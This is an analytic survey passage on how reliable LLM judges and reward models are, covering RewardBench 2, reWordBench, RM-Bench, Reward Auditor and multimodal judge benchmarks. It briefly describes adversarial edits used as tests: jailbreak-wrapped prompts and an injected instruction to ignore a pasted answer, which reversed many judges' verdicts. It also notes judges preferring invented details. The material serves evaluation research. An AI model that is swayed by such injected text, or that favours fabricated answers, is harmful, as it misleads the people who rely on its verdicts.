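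Similarly, taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is correct. If each verdict on a pair has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of nine independent verdicts is right 73% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

Unlike a preference for long answers, position bias largely cancels out when the tester averages verdicts over both orders of the answers, because it helps an answer in one order and hurts it in the other. Repeating the test in the same order removes neither bias.

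*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) measured the benefit of asking a judge the same question repeatedly, using data from March and April 2026. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 rated each of the four answers to a prompt from 1 to 10, without a reasoning phase and at temperature 1. The test excluded the Ties domain, leaving 1,753 prompts.

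| Accuracy (%) by number of ratings averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 |

Three ratings give about two-thirds of the full model's gain from repetition. Eight ratings from the mini model cost 1.2 times as much as one from the full model and are 7.5 points more accurate. Repetition helped even at temperature zero, raising the full model's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which is further evidence that this setting does not guarantee identical ratings.

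Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule. Lail gives no credit for ties, which are common with single whole-number scores but rare with averages of eight. The full model's ties fell from 353 to 77, while the number of prompts on which it clearly preferred a wrong answer rose, by subtraction, from about 136 to 243. Many of the former ties therefore became preferences for a wrong answer. If every tie had been between the right answer and one wrong one, RewardBench 2's partial-credit rule would have given scores of 81.9% and 83.7%, a gain of about two points instead of ten. The actual gain under partial credit depends on how many ties included the right answer.

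The full and mini models also kept disagreeing. They chose the same winner on 65.1% of prompts with one rating from the mini model, 77.5% with five and 78.7% with eight. More ratings would probably not remove the remaining disagreement, which affects about a fifth of the prompts. Only one answer to each prompt is right, so at least one of the models is wrong whenever they disagree.

The best way to combine runs depends on the kind of error the judge makes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had judges mark 200 proofs several times. Some judges were too lenient, so the researchers accepted a proof only if three runs of the same judge all passed it. This raised GPT-OSS's accuracy from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%, and Gemma's from 81.0% to 84.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already balanced between leniency and strictness. Its single runs ranged from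 86.0% to 90.5%, and neither requiring unanimity nor taking a majority vote beat the best of them.

Using several different models can also cancel some of each model's individual biases, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, give a formula for this. If $N$ judges are equally noisy and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\gamma$, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

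$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\gamma}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than two. Acharya and colleagues measured typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between language models and conclude that the benefit levels off at about two or three judges.

Acharya and colleagues also warn that one faulty judge can distort an average. The software in their tests recorded a zero whenever it could not read a judge's output, which happened on up to a third of items for the smallest model. If two judges give an answer 4 points and the third's output is unreadable, the mean is 2.7 but the median is still 4. They recommend a version of the median that works for several scores at once. It protects against a minority of faulty judges, but if two of the three prefer long answers, the result will favor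 long answers too. Detecting such a shared bias requires evidence from outside the panel, such as checked answers or human verdicts.

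## Does a judge's verdict survive changes of wording and style?

A scalar reward model passes tests that repeat a query or swap the order of the answers, but it may still give very different scores to two texts with the same meaning. Training fits its scores to the particular texts in the preference pairs, and the usual loss does not require a paraphrase or a copy with a typo or different layout to get the same score as the original.

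Suppose the chosen answer leads by a margin $m = r_c - r_r$, and an edit changes the two scores by $\delta_c$ and $\delta_r$. The verdict reverses if

$$\delta_r - \delta_c > m.$$

When two answers have similar scores, an edit that affects one score slightly more than the other can reverse their ranking. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct answer a score of 4.48 and a wrong answer that differed by one word a score of 4.47. With seven extra words of padding, the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

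### The 28 changes in reWordBench

*reWordBench*, by researchers at Meta and MIT, alters items from the first RewardBench in 28 ways and compares a judge's accuracy before and after.

Nine of the changes follow fixed templates. Five put quotation marks around the texts, add spaces around punctuation, or append a random username, a web link or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Two paste the chosen answer into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and two encode the prompt in a letter-shifting cipher. The templates preserve the meaning, although the cipher also tests whether the judge can decode the prompt.

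Ten changes imitate noise in everyday text. They include paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, typos and a missing word. Most can alter the meaning. The researchers filtered some of the results for similarity and checked examples by hand, but "Dolphin and shark" still became "Dolphin in Shark", and the request "Name two animal species" became the statement "It names two animal species". The exception replaces Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, so a reader cannot see the change.

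The other nine apply to particular subjects. Four alter Python programs without changing what they do, for instance by shortening variable names or adding comments. One swaps the answer formats in mathematics. Four wrap dangerous requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to keep a chatbot from refusing. This rewording should not change which answer is better.

The tests covered seven scalar reward models and three generative judges from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, plus GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy before and after some of the changes for four of these models. The first two are scalar reward models and the others are generative judges.

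| Change | GRM 8B | Skywork 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web link | 90 → 90 | 92 → 89 | 93 → 93 | 84 → 83 |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 90 → 82 | 91 → 87 | 92 → 90 | 85 → 82 |
| Paraphrase | 90 → 78 | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 | 85 → 79 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 51 | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 | 85 → 76 |
| Chosen answer pasted before the prompt | 92 → 58 | 91 → 82 | 95 → 81 | 88 → 85 |
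| Exchanged formats in mathematics | 91 → 86 | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 | 79 → 59 |
| "Bad" after every line of both programs | 96 → 88 | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 96 |
| "Bad" in the correct program, "good" in the faulty one | 96 → 32 | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 | 99 → 69 |

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of all 11 judges by 7 to 16 points. Replacing letters with look-alikes left the ten public models with scores of 51 to 63%, although the text looked the same on screen. Edits did the most damage when they differed between the two answers. Adding the comment "bad" to both programs lowered most judges' scores only slightly, but adding "bad" to the correct program and "good" to the other reversed most verdicts.

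Swapping the formats of the mathematics answers shows whether judges simply pick the boxed one. None of the 11 judges fell below 50%, so the box was at most one cue among several, though the Skywork model lost 23 points and GPT-4o about 19. InternLM2 20B, another scalar model, lost nothing in this test but fell from 87% to 32% under one jailbreak. Self-taught Evaluator 70B, a generative judge, fell from 91% to 8% under the same jailbreak, while the Skywork 8B model lost only one point. Neither a judge's size nor its type predicts these weaknesses well.

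These totals understate the number of reversed verdicts. GRM's accuracy fell from 90% to 78% on paraphrases, so at least 12% of its verdicts changed. As many as 32% could have changed if GRM got every item right that it had first got wrong.

Two models' results need particular caution. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 79% on the unaltered items, compared with the 94.3% Skywork reported for RewardBench. QRM 8B, also from the top of the leaderboard, scored 71%, and appending the empty phrases raised its accuracy to 83%. *reWordBench* counts every item equally, unlike RewardBench, but that difference is unlikely to explain such large gaps. A fault in the setup, like those in Ai2's software, is a plausible cause.

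The scalar model that did best on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. The top three models were within half a point of one another, so small random differences could reorder them.

### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

The same researchers tried to correct the problem in training. They started from a Llama 3 chat model and used HelpSteer2, in which people rate each answer. For every answer $y$ with human rating $s$, a language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, and the reward model learned to minimise

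$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating, and the second pulls the scores of the two versions together. A model that gave every answer the same score would minimize the second term, so $\alpha$ can't be too large. The main experiments used $\alpha = 10$.

| RewardBench section | Standard training: original → altered (%) | With paraphrase term: original → altered (%) |
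|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The fall in accuracy roughly halved in Chat and Chat Hard, partly because the new model was less accurate on the original items. In Chat, the fall shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better results on altered items and 3.1 from worse results on the originals. In Safety, the new model was worse on both, perhaps because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples. Adding the paraphrases as training examples with the same ratings helped less in every section.

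More surprisingly, the extra term also helped with changes unlike paraphrasing. When the prompt began with the chosen answer and an instruction to ignore it, accuracy was 28.2% with standard training and 65.8% with the extra term. In Chat Hard, however, paraphrasing still lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 under standard training. The model evidently became less sensitive to edits in general, rather than learning to recognise paraphrases.

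The researchers also used both reward models to pick the best of 64 answers (best-of-N sampling) and to train a chatbot on the selected answers. Language-model judges preferred the results from the more robust model in up to 59% of comparisons. When the outputs were nearly equal in length, the judges preferred that model's results in 47 to 58% of comparisons. These samples contained only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the advantage is small and uncertain.

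### Subtle errors and three difficulty settings

*reWordBench* makes the same kind of edit to both answers in most of its tests. RM-Bench instead gives the two answers different styles to see whether a judge will prefer a well-presented wrong answer to a plain correct one.

Most of the answers in RM-Bench come from GPT-4o, so a judge can't pick the better one just by recognizing which model is stronger. For Chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a factual error into its own answer, guided by 23 examples, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until it had produced both a correct and an incorrect solution, using reference answers and unit tests to tell them apart. The exception is Safety, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

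Each answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed plain text and a detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing the three chosen versions with the three rejected ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, split evenly among three settings. In the easy setting, the chosen answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal setting, both have the same style, and in the hard setting, the rejected answer is more elaborate.

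A judge that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles match, would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. Real reward models show the same pattern in a milder form.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only (hypothetical) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B, 2024 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
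| Skywork 8B, 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B, 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM strongly favours elaborate answers and SOLAR slightly favours short ones. Suppose a judge follows style on a share $s$ of the comparisons where the styles differ, and otherwise has its normal accuracy $n$. Then

$$\text{easy} = s + (1-s)\,n, \qquad \text{hard} = (1-s)\,n,$$

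so the difference between the two settings is $s$. For BTRM, that gives 56% and predicts scores of 87% and 31%, close to the actual 91% and 35%. A hard score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a judge knows less than a coin. It means that style often overrides what the judge knows.

At launch, 13 of the 20 best models scored below 50% on hard. Skywork 8B, the overall leader, scored 46.6%, which the paper's abstract wrongly calls an average. Its lowest hard scores were in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%), where style should matter least. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B rates correctness and verbosity separately, but it also failed to distinguish the two outside the Safety domain.

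Scores have since risen a great deal. *Skill-RM* lists 92.8% for Skywork's eight-billion-parameter V2 Llama model and 91.5% for its own generative judge, while Skywork's 40M version reached 96.0%. Between the two Skywork models in the table, the gap between easy and hard accuracy shrinks from 42 to 22 points, but normal accuracy also rises by 11 points, so the progress isn't only in style.

Some of the rise may come from changes in the test or in how people run it. InternLM2 20B scored 50.7% on hard at launch but 62.8% in Skywork's later comparison, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces. The number of Chat items is also unclear, since Liu and colleagues give 183 in their text and 129 in a table. The Chat percentages published at launch fit 183, but the total of 1,327 items in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) fits 129.

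Reducing a style preference can lower a reward model's score in the easy setting. *Patterning in Practice* changed the training of a Gemma 2 9B reward model to reduce its bias. The model's hard score rose from 42.4% to 52.6% and its easy score fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, while normal accuracy moved by less than a point. The average rose by only 1.7 points, so a reader who saw only the average would miss most of the effect.

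### Measuring lost confidence

Both benchmarks count right and wrong verdicts, so their scores don't change when an edit only makes a judge less confident. For example, a judge's confidence in the chosen answer might fall from 95% to 70% on one pair, from 85% to 62% on a second and from 75% to 55% on a third. Its accuracy would still be 100%, but further small edits could now reverse its verdicts.

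Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for such losses. They convert the margin on each pair into a confidence $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and calculate the difference $\Delta_i$ between the confidence before and after the edit. The effect size is

$$e = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta_i}.$$

If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The method therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. It also adjusts for the number of edits tested, because testing more edits makes a false positive more likely.

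Compared with counting reversals, this test uses information from every pair and separates a consistent loss from random variation. Zang and colleagues frame the question as a shift in the whole distribution of confidence, but their test relies on the average difference. It would therefore miss an edit that raises confidence on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half, even if the edit reversed many verdicts. The effect size is also a poor measure of how much confidence was lost. An average fall of 5 points with a standard deviation of 10 gives an effect size of 0.5, as does a fall of half a point with a standard deviation of one.

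An audit of 26 judges on RM-Bench used five edits to the prompts and five to the answers. On the Chat items, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 judges, replacing words with synonyms lowered that of 20, and rewriting the answers at greater length lowered that of only four. SOLAR, which favours short answers on RM-Bench, had the largest effects in the audit's table, 0.77 for length and 0.91 for Markdown. Skywork's V2 Llama model became more confident after the same two edits.

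A judge can pass this audit and still be inaccurate. Tulu 2 DPO 13B showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten edits, but it averages only 63.8% on RM-Bench. Skywork's V2 Qwen3 8B lost confidence under two of the edits and averages 82.6%. Robustness results need an accuracy figure beside them because a judge's confidence can't fall much if it is always low.

Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train chatbots, once on clean data and once on altered data. The more a reward model's performance had dropped in the audit, the worse the chatbot trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.88). But they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out the models in between tends to strengthen a correlation.

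### When style is part of quality

Presentation is sometimes part of what makes an answer good, so the assumption behind these tests, that the edit should not matter, does not always hold. Headings help a reader find a step in a long set of instructions, and a program with "bad" after every line is harder to maintain. A judge that ignored presentation entirely would be robust to these edits but would miss things users care about.

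*reWordBench* accepts that quotation marks around an answer could justify a lower score, so it mainly checks the ranking rather than the scores, and usually edits both answers. This approach works for web links and look-alike letters, which affect both answers alike, but less well for typos and paraphrases. A random typo may change the one word that made an answer correct, and a paraphrase may repair the flaw in the rejected answer.

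RM-Bench's problem is length. Its short Chat answers average 40 tokens and its formatted ones more than 400, so the short version omits most of the content. This may explain many of the labels that Land and Bikel's audit flagged there. Removing Markdown leaves the content nearly unchanged, so reporting the comparisons between plain and formatted detailed answers separately would give a cleaner measure of formatting bias. The problem is less serious in mathematics and code, where a neat layout doesn't make up for a wrong result.

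Translation is also a doubtful case. Zang and colleagues describe the restyled answers as equivalent in meaning, but elsewhere say that synonyms and translation alter the "semantic core". If a user writes in English and both answers are in a language they can't read, the difference between the answers matters less to them, so a judge could reasonably become less confident about which is better.

People could settle many of these cases by judging the altered pairs without seeing the originals. If they reversed their preference on 5% of paraphrased pairs and a judge did so on 20%, most of the judge's reversals would be errors. If people and the judge reversed their preferences on nearly the same pairs, the judge would be responding to real differences in quality.

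## How well do judges compare written answers about images?

A judge must correctly recognise what an image shows before it can compare answers about it. If a user asks how many people are in a photo and the two answers are "three" and "four", the judge cannot tell which is right from writing quality or general knowledge. Most judges in this research are vision-language models used as generative judges, so their recognition errors can carry over to their verdicts.

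A judge that sees an image correctly may still prefer whichever answer sounds better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of a park bench and a question about the park's name. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model answered that the image doesn't show one when it was asked the question directly.

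### How Meta built Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) extends the RewardBench format to images. Meta released the benchmark in February 2025. It has 5,211 triplets, each made up of a prompt with an image, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The triplets cover six areas, and all the answers are text or code. Its successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, adds generated images. The table gives the accuracy of three judges from December 2024.

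| Part | Items | Source of the label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Three annotators | 62.6 | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| General preference | 654 | Three annotators | 67.8 | 67.7 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge | 630 | Answer key, then three experts | 73.9 | 66.3 | 55.5 |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 514 | Answer key, then three experts | 68.6 | 68.9 | 50.6 |
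| Reasoning: code | 582 | Existing code | 65.1 | 55.5 | 51.7 |
| Safety: bias | 508 | "Unclear" is always right | 76.8 | 94.5 | 20.9 |
| Safety: toxicity | 500 | Existing labels | 60.6 | 58.2 | 50.4 |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | Answer key | 85.6 | 87.2 | 55.8 |
| All items | 5,211 | | 72.0 | 72.0 | 52.4 |

For the two general areas, the team picked two of six vision-language models at random to answer each prompt, for example a request to describe an image in detail. Three annotators decided whether each answer was correct and which was better. Pairs with exactly one correct answer went into general correctness, and pairs with two correct or two wrong answers went into general preference. The team dropped a pair if the annotators gave three different verdicts or if most of them saw no difference.

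For knowledge and mathematics, a single model answered each question ten times, and the team chose one answer with the right result and one with a wrong result. Using the same model for both keeps their style similar. The team discarded about 20% of the prompts because all ten answers were right or all were wrong. Experts then read the reasoning behind each right result and rejected about 40% of the remaining items because the reasoning was flawed. A benchmark that relied only on the answer key would have kept those items. Most of their labels would probably still have been correct, since a right result with flawed reasoning is usually better than a wrong one, but a judge that noticed the flaw would have had a harder choice.

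Meta paid the annotators $250 an hour, but they often disagreed at first. Some marked answers as wrong over doubtful details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. New instructions told them to count only major errors and omissions, and the share of correctness judgements on which all three agreed rose from 61% to 75%. When three people answer yes or no, a split vote still contains one agreeing pair out of three, so the average agreement between two annotators rose from 74% to 83%. These figures are not corrected for chance, and three people guessing at random would all agree 25% of the time. Part of the gain comes from asking a narrower question, because an answer with several small errors can now count as correct.

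Yasunaga and colleagues call the whole benchmark expert-annotated, but this procedure covers only 2,421 items (46%). The labels for the rest come from existing data. In 300 of the code items, the chosen answer is the original LaTeX source of an image and the rejected one comes from a model, so a judge could find the chosen answer by recognising which one a model wrote, as in RewardBench's mathematics items. Judges' low scores on code suggest that they rarely did this.

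### Far below chance on the bias items

A judge that guessed at random on the 508 bias items would usually score between 46% and 54%. Llama 3.2 11B scored 20.9%, so it could tell the two answers apart but systematically preferred the wrong one. Reversing its verdicts on these items would give it 79.1%, more than GPT-4o's 74.8%, and would raise its overall score from 52.4% to 58.0%.

A typical bias item pairs an image of a person with the question of whether they are rich or poor. The chosen answer is "unclear", and the rejected one is a guess based on appearance. Llama's low score could come from following stereotypes or from favoring any definite answer over "unclear". Gemini's 94.5% is also ambiguous, because a judge that always chose "unclear" would score 100%. Adding questions that can be answered from the image, where "unclear" is wrong, would help distinguish judges that use the image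 from those that always favor one type of answer.

The team showed each pair of answers to the judge only once, in random order. The random order keeps position bias from favouring either answer on average, but the team didn't test whether the judge would give the same verdict with the order reversed. Verdicts that depend only on position are right about half the time, so given Llama's result on the bias pairs, they can make up at most about 42% of its verdicts there. On at least about 58% of those pairs, Llama would have preferred the wrong answer in either order.

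### VL-RewardBench selects pairs that models get wrong

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* to be a harder test. They took pairs from five existing preference collections and had four small vision-language models, of about seven billion parameters each, judge every pair three times in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs on which each model's majority verdict was wrong. Annotators then removed about three-quarters of these for wrong labels, two wrong answers, poor images or differences only in style, which left 932. The models' apparent errors were therefore often due to faults in the label or the comparison.

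The other 318 pairs test reasoning. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered exam and mathematics questions about images, and the team paired answers whose lengths differed by less than about 10%. GPT-4o drafted the labels and people checked them. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.70.

Li and colleagues also sorted 895 pairs by the error in the rejected answer. In 531 pairs, that answer was wrong about whether an object was present, and in 184 it misread something such as text, a place or a face. The rest had wrong attributes (69), wrong counts (60) or other errors (51).

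The highest-scoring judges on VL-RewardBench at launch were Gemini 1.5 Pro with 67.2% and GPT-4o with 65.8%. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%. Because VL-RewardBench selects pairs that judges are likely to get wrong, its scores greatly overstate how often judges err on the collections those pairs came from.

Scores below 50% need even more careful interpretation. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3%, but it was one of the four models whose mistakes Li and colleagues used to select test pairs. It misjudged all 932 filtered pairs during selection, then got about 22% of them right in the final test. If the instructions were the same both times, asking again was enough to change roughly a fifth of its verdicts.

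The selection also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that judges fail more at perception than at reasoning. GPT-4o mini was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object is present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But only the perception pairs were filtered for difficulty, using the small models. A fair comparison would filter both kinds of pairs the same way, or filter neither.

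Each judge in the main results voted five times per pair. Repeated voting helped GPT-4o, whose average over the three task types rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6 when going from one vote to five. Such losses would be expected on pairs chosen for being misleading, because a judge's usual verdict on them is often wrong.

### Scores since 2024

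The December 2024 scores include 500 toxicity items that are not public. These items come from a collection called Hateful Memes, whose licence did not let Meta release them, so outsiders have only 4,711 items. Leaving out the toxicity items raises Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 72.0% to 73.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 73.2%. Later results on the public items should be compared with these higher figures.

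*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on both benchmarks and introduces a reward model called VL-MDR. For each prompt, VL-MDR picks the three most relevant of 21 aspects, such as counting or object location, scores the answer on each and combines the scores into one. The paper's totals for Multimodal RewardBench leave out toxicity and are not all calculated the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total is a plain average of seven parts, while VL-MDR's total weights each part by its number of items. The table here weights the parts by number of items for every judge.

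| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench, without toxicity (%) | VL-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.2 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| VL-MDR 7B | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward 7B | 68.0 | 66.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think 7B | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward 7B | 65.7 | 73.0 |

When the same rule is applied to both models, VL-MDR trails Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 4.6 points on Multimodal RewardBench, rather than the published 2.9. The four large commercial models are within a point of one another, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points. Claude's overall score changed little from version 3.5 to 3.7, but its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 76.3% in mathematics and from 65.1% to 71.3% in code, and fell from 67.8% to 60.7% on general preference.

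The small reward models do best on VL-RewardBench and worst on Multimodal RewardBench, partly because the two benchmarks test different material. About 60% of VL-RewardBench is pairs about invented or misread visual details, while Multimodal RewardBench has many knowledge and code items, on which small models are weak. VL-MDR, for example, scored only 45.2% on code.

Contamination could also contribute. VL-RewardBench took its filtered pairs from five public collections that developers use for training, and four of them also supplied training pairs for VL-MDR. VL-MDR's 73.1% is a fair result only if its developers removed the overlapping pairs before training. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) removed questions that also appear in VL-RewardBench before training their judges.

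Differences in procedure can affect scores more than differences between models. Zou and colleagues corrected some labels in VL-RewardBench and then measured 61.1% for GPT-4o, 4.7 points less than Li and colleagues had found. They measured 57.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, far below the 67.2% that Li and colleagues reported for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the procedures differed, this gap doesn't show that the newer model is the worse judge.

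### Can a judge follow one named criterion?

An overall verdict doesn't show which qualities a judge rewards. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) has judges compare two answers on one criterion at a time, such as clarity or the absence of invented details. When one answer is clearer and the other is more accurate, a judge that picks its overall favorite on both criteria will get one of them wrong.

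The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 verdicts, each on a single criterion. There are five possible criteria for open-ended tasks and five for reasoning. Three doctoral students from a group of nine judged each pair of answers. Xiong and colleagues kept a verdict only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. In each reasoning pair, the final results are either both right or both wrong, so checking them doesn't help a judge choose between the answers.

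| Judge | Open-ended: single criterion | All criteria | Conflicts | Reasoning: single criterion | All criteria | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 32.8 | 43.1 | 80.9 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 29.8 | 38.5 | 77.4 | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 69.8 | 41.3 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 | 28.8 | 37.9 | 73.1 | 41.3 | 52.3 |
| UnifiedReward 7B | 55.2 | 18.1 | 8.4 | 59.5 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
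| Random guessing | 50 | about 10 | 25 | 50 | about 10 | 25 |

"All criteria" is the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right. The best open-ended result is 32.8%. Each prompt has 3.3 criteria on average, so a judge that gets 69.7% of criteria right, with independent errors, would get them all right on about 30% of prompts. The 32.8% therefore adds little information beyond the accuracy on single criteria.

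The conflict score is more informative. It measures how often a judge gets two criteria right when people preferred a different answer under each. UnifiedReward 7B, a model trained as a judge, did so in 8.4% of open-ended cases, compared with 25% for guessing. It must usually have picked the same answer whichever criterion the instructions specified. Xiong and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to training on overall preferences.

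A judge's average score can also be a poor guide to how well it does a particular job. On open-ended tasks, GPT-5 was right on 75.7% of comparisons about invented details but only 58.6% of those about expressiveness. GPT-4o was better on expressiveness (76.2%) than on invented details (65.8%). GPT-5 would probably be the better choice for checking image captions for false details, even though GPT-4o has a slightly higher average.

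Like VL-RewardBench, Multi-Crit leaves out easy cases. Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all preferred the same answer overall, and then mostly kept pairs in which each answer was better on at least one criterion. Judges would probably do better on ordinary pairs, in which one answer is often better in every respect.

### How far does text outweigh the image?

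Zou and colleagues tested how much judges rely on the image by removing it. On VL-RewardBench, the accuracy of six judges fell by only 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, went from 61.1% to 57.9%. Zou and colleagues call judges "nearly blind" to images, but the small drop has other possible explanations. The image could have corrected many verdicts and made almost as many others wrong, leaving little net change. Judges may also be able to spot some errors from the text alone, for instance when an answer mentions an object unlikely to appear in such a scene.

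They then looked at which answer was more informative, meaning that it offered more explanation, facts or context. GPT-4o decided this from the text alone. On an older benchmark called MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o as judge was right on 85.3% of pairs when people had preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% when they had preferred the less informative one. If the second kind makes up a share $w$ of the benchmark, total accuracy is

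$$85.3\,(1-w) + 26.3\,w.$$

In the original benchmark, $w$ is 0.32 and the total is 66%. The total would be 56% with equal numbers of both kinds, so the judge's apparent reliability depends heavily on how often the fuller answer is right.

Bias explains only part of the 59-point gap. Pairs in which the sparser answer wins may be harder or have more wrong labels, and GPT-4o both sorted the pairs and judged them. Length also explains some of the gap, which was still 44.6 points among pairs of nearly equal length. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller gap of 40.6 points, or 33.7 at nearly equal length.

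Judges can compare answers more accurately if they check them against the image first. Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into a reference text and then compare the original answers with that text. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where the less informative answer was better, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance. In a timing test with another model, the method took about twice as long.

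Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured more directly how text influences judges. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation given with the answer. Fourteen judges accepted or rejected each answer individually. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with an ordinary, plausible one. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect.

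The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to 12.6%. To separate general leniency from a loss of ability, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, $R_c$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, then

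$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means the judge distinguishes right from wrong answers better, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily. The average rates above give a $d'$ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. With explanations, the judges were more lenient but not clearly worse at telling right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so it reflected little of this change.

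The judges made some use of the image. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank one for 11 judges, $d'$ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation. The effect of text also varied between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations, and its tendency to accept answers hardly changed.

Cai and colleagues tested single answers, so the effect on preference pairs is less certain. If both answers have equally plausible explanations, a judge may be more lenient towards both without changing which one it prefers. The risk of error is greater when a short correct answer is paired with a wrong one that has a long explanation. M-JudgeBench, the benchmark in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models*, includes such pairs, but takes them from questions on which every model that supplied answers had failed to reason correctly. A judge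 that picks the wrong answer in these pairs may have been influenced by the explanation or may be unable to solve the problem.

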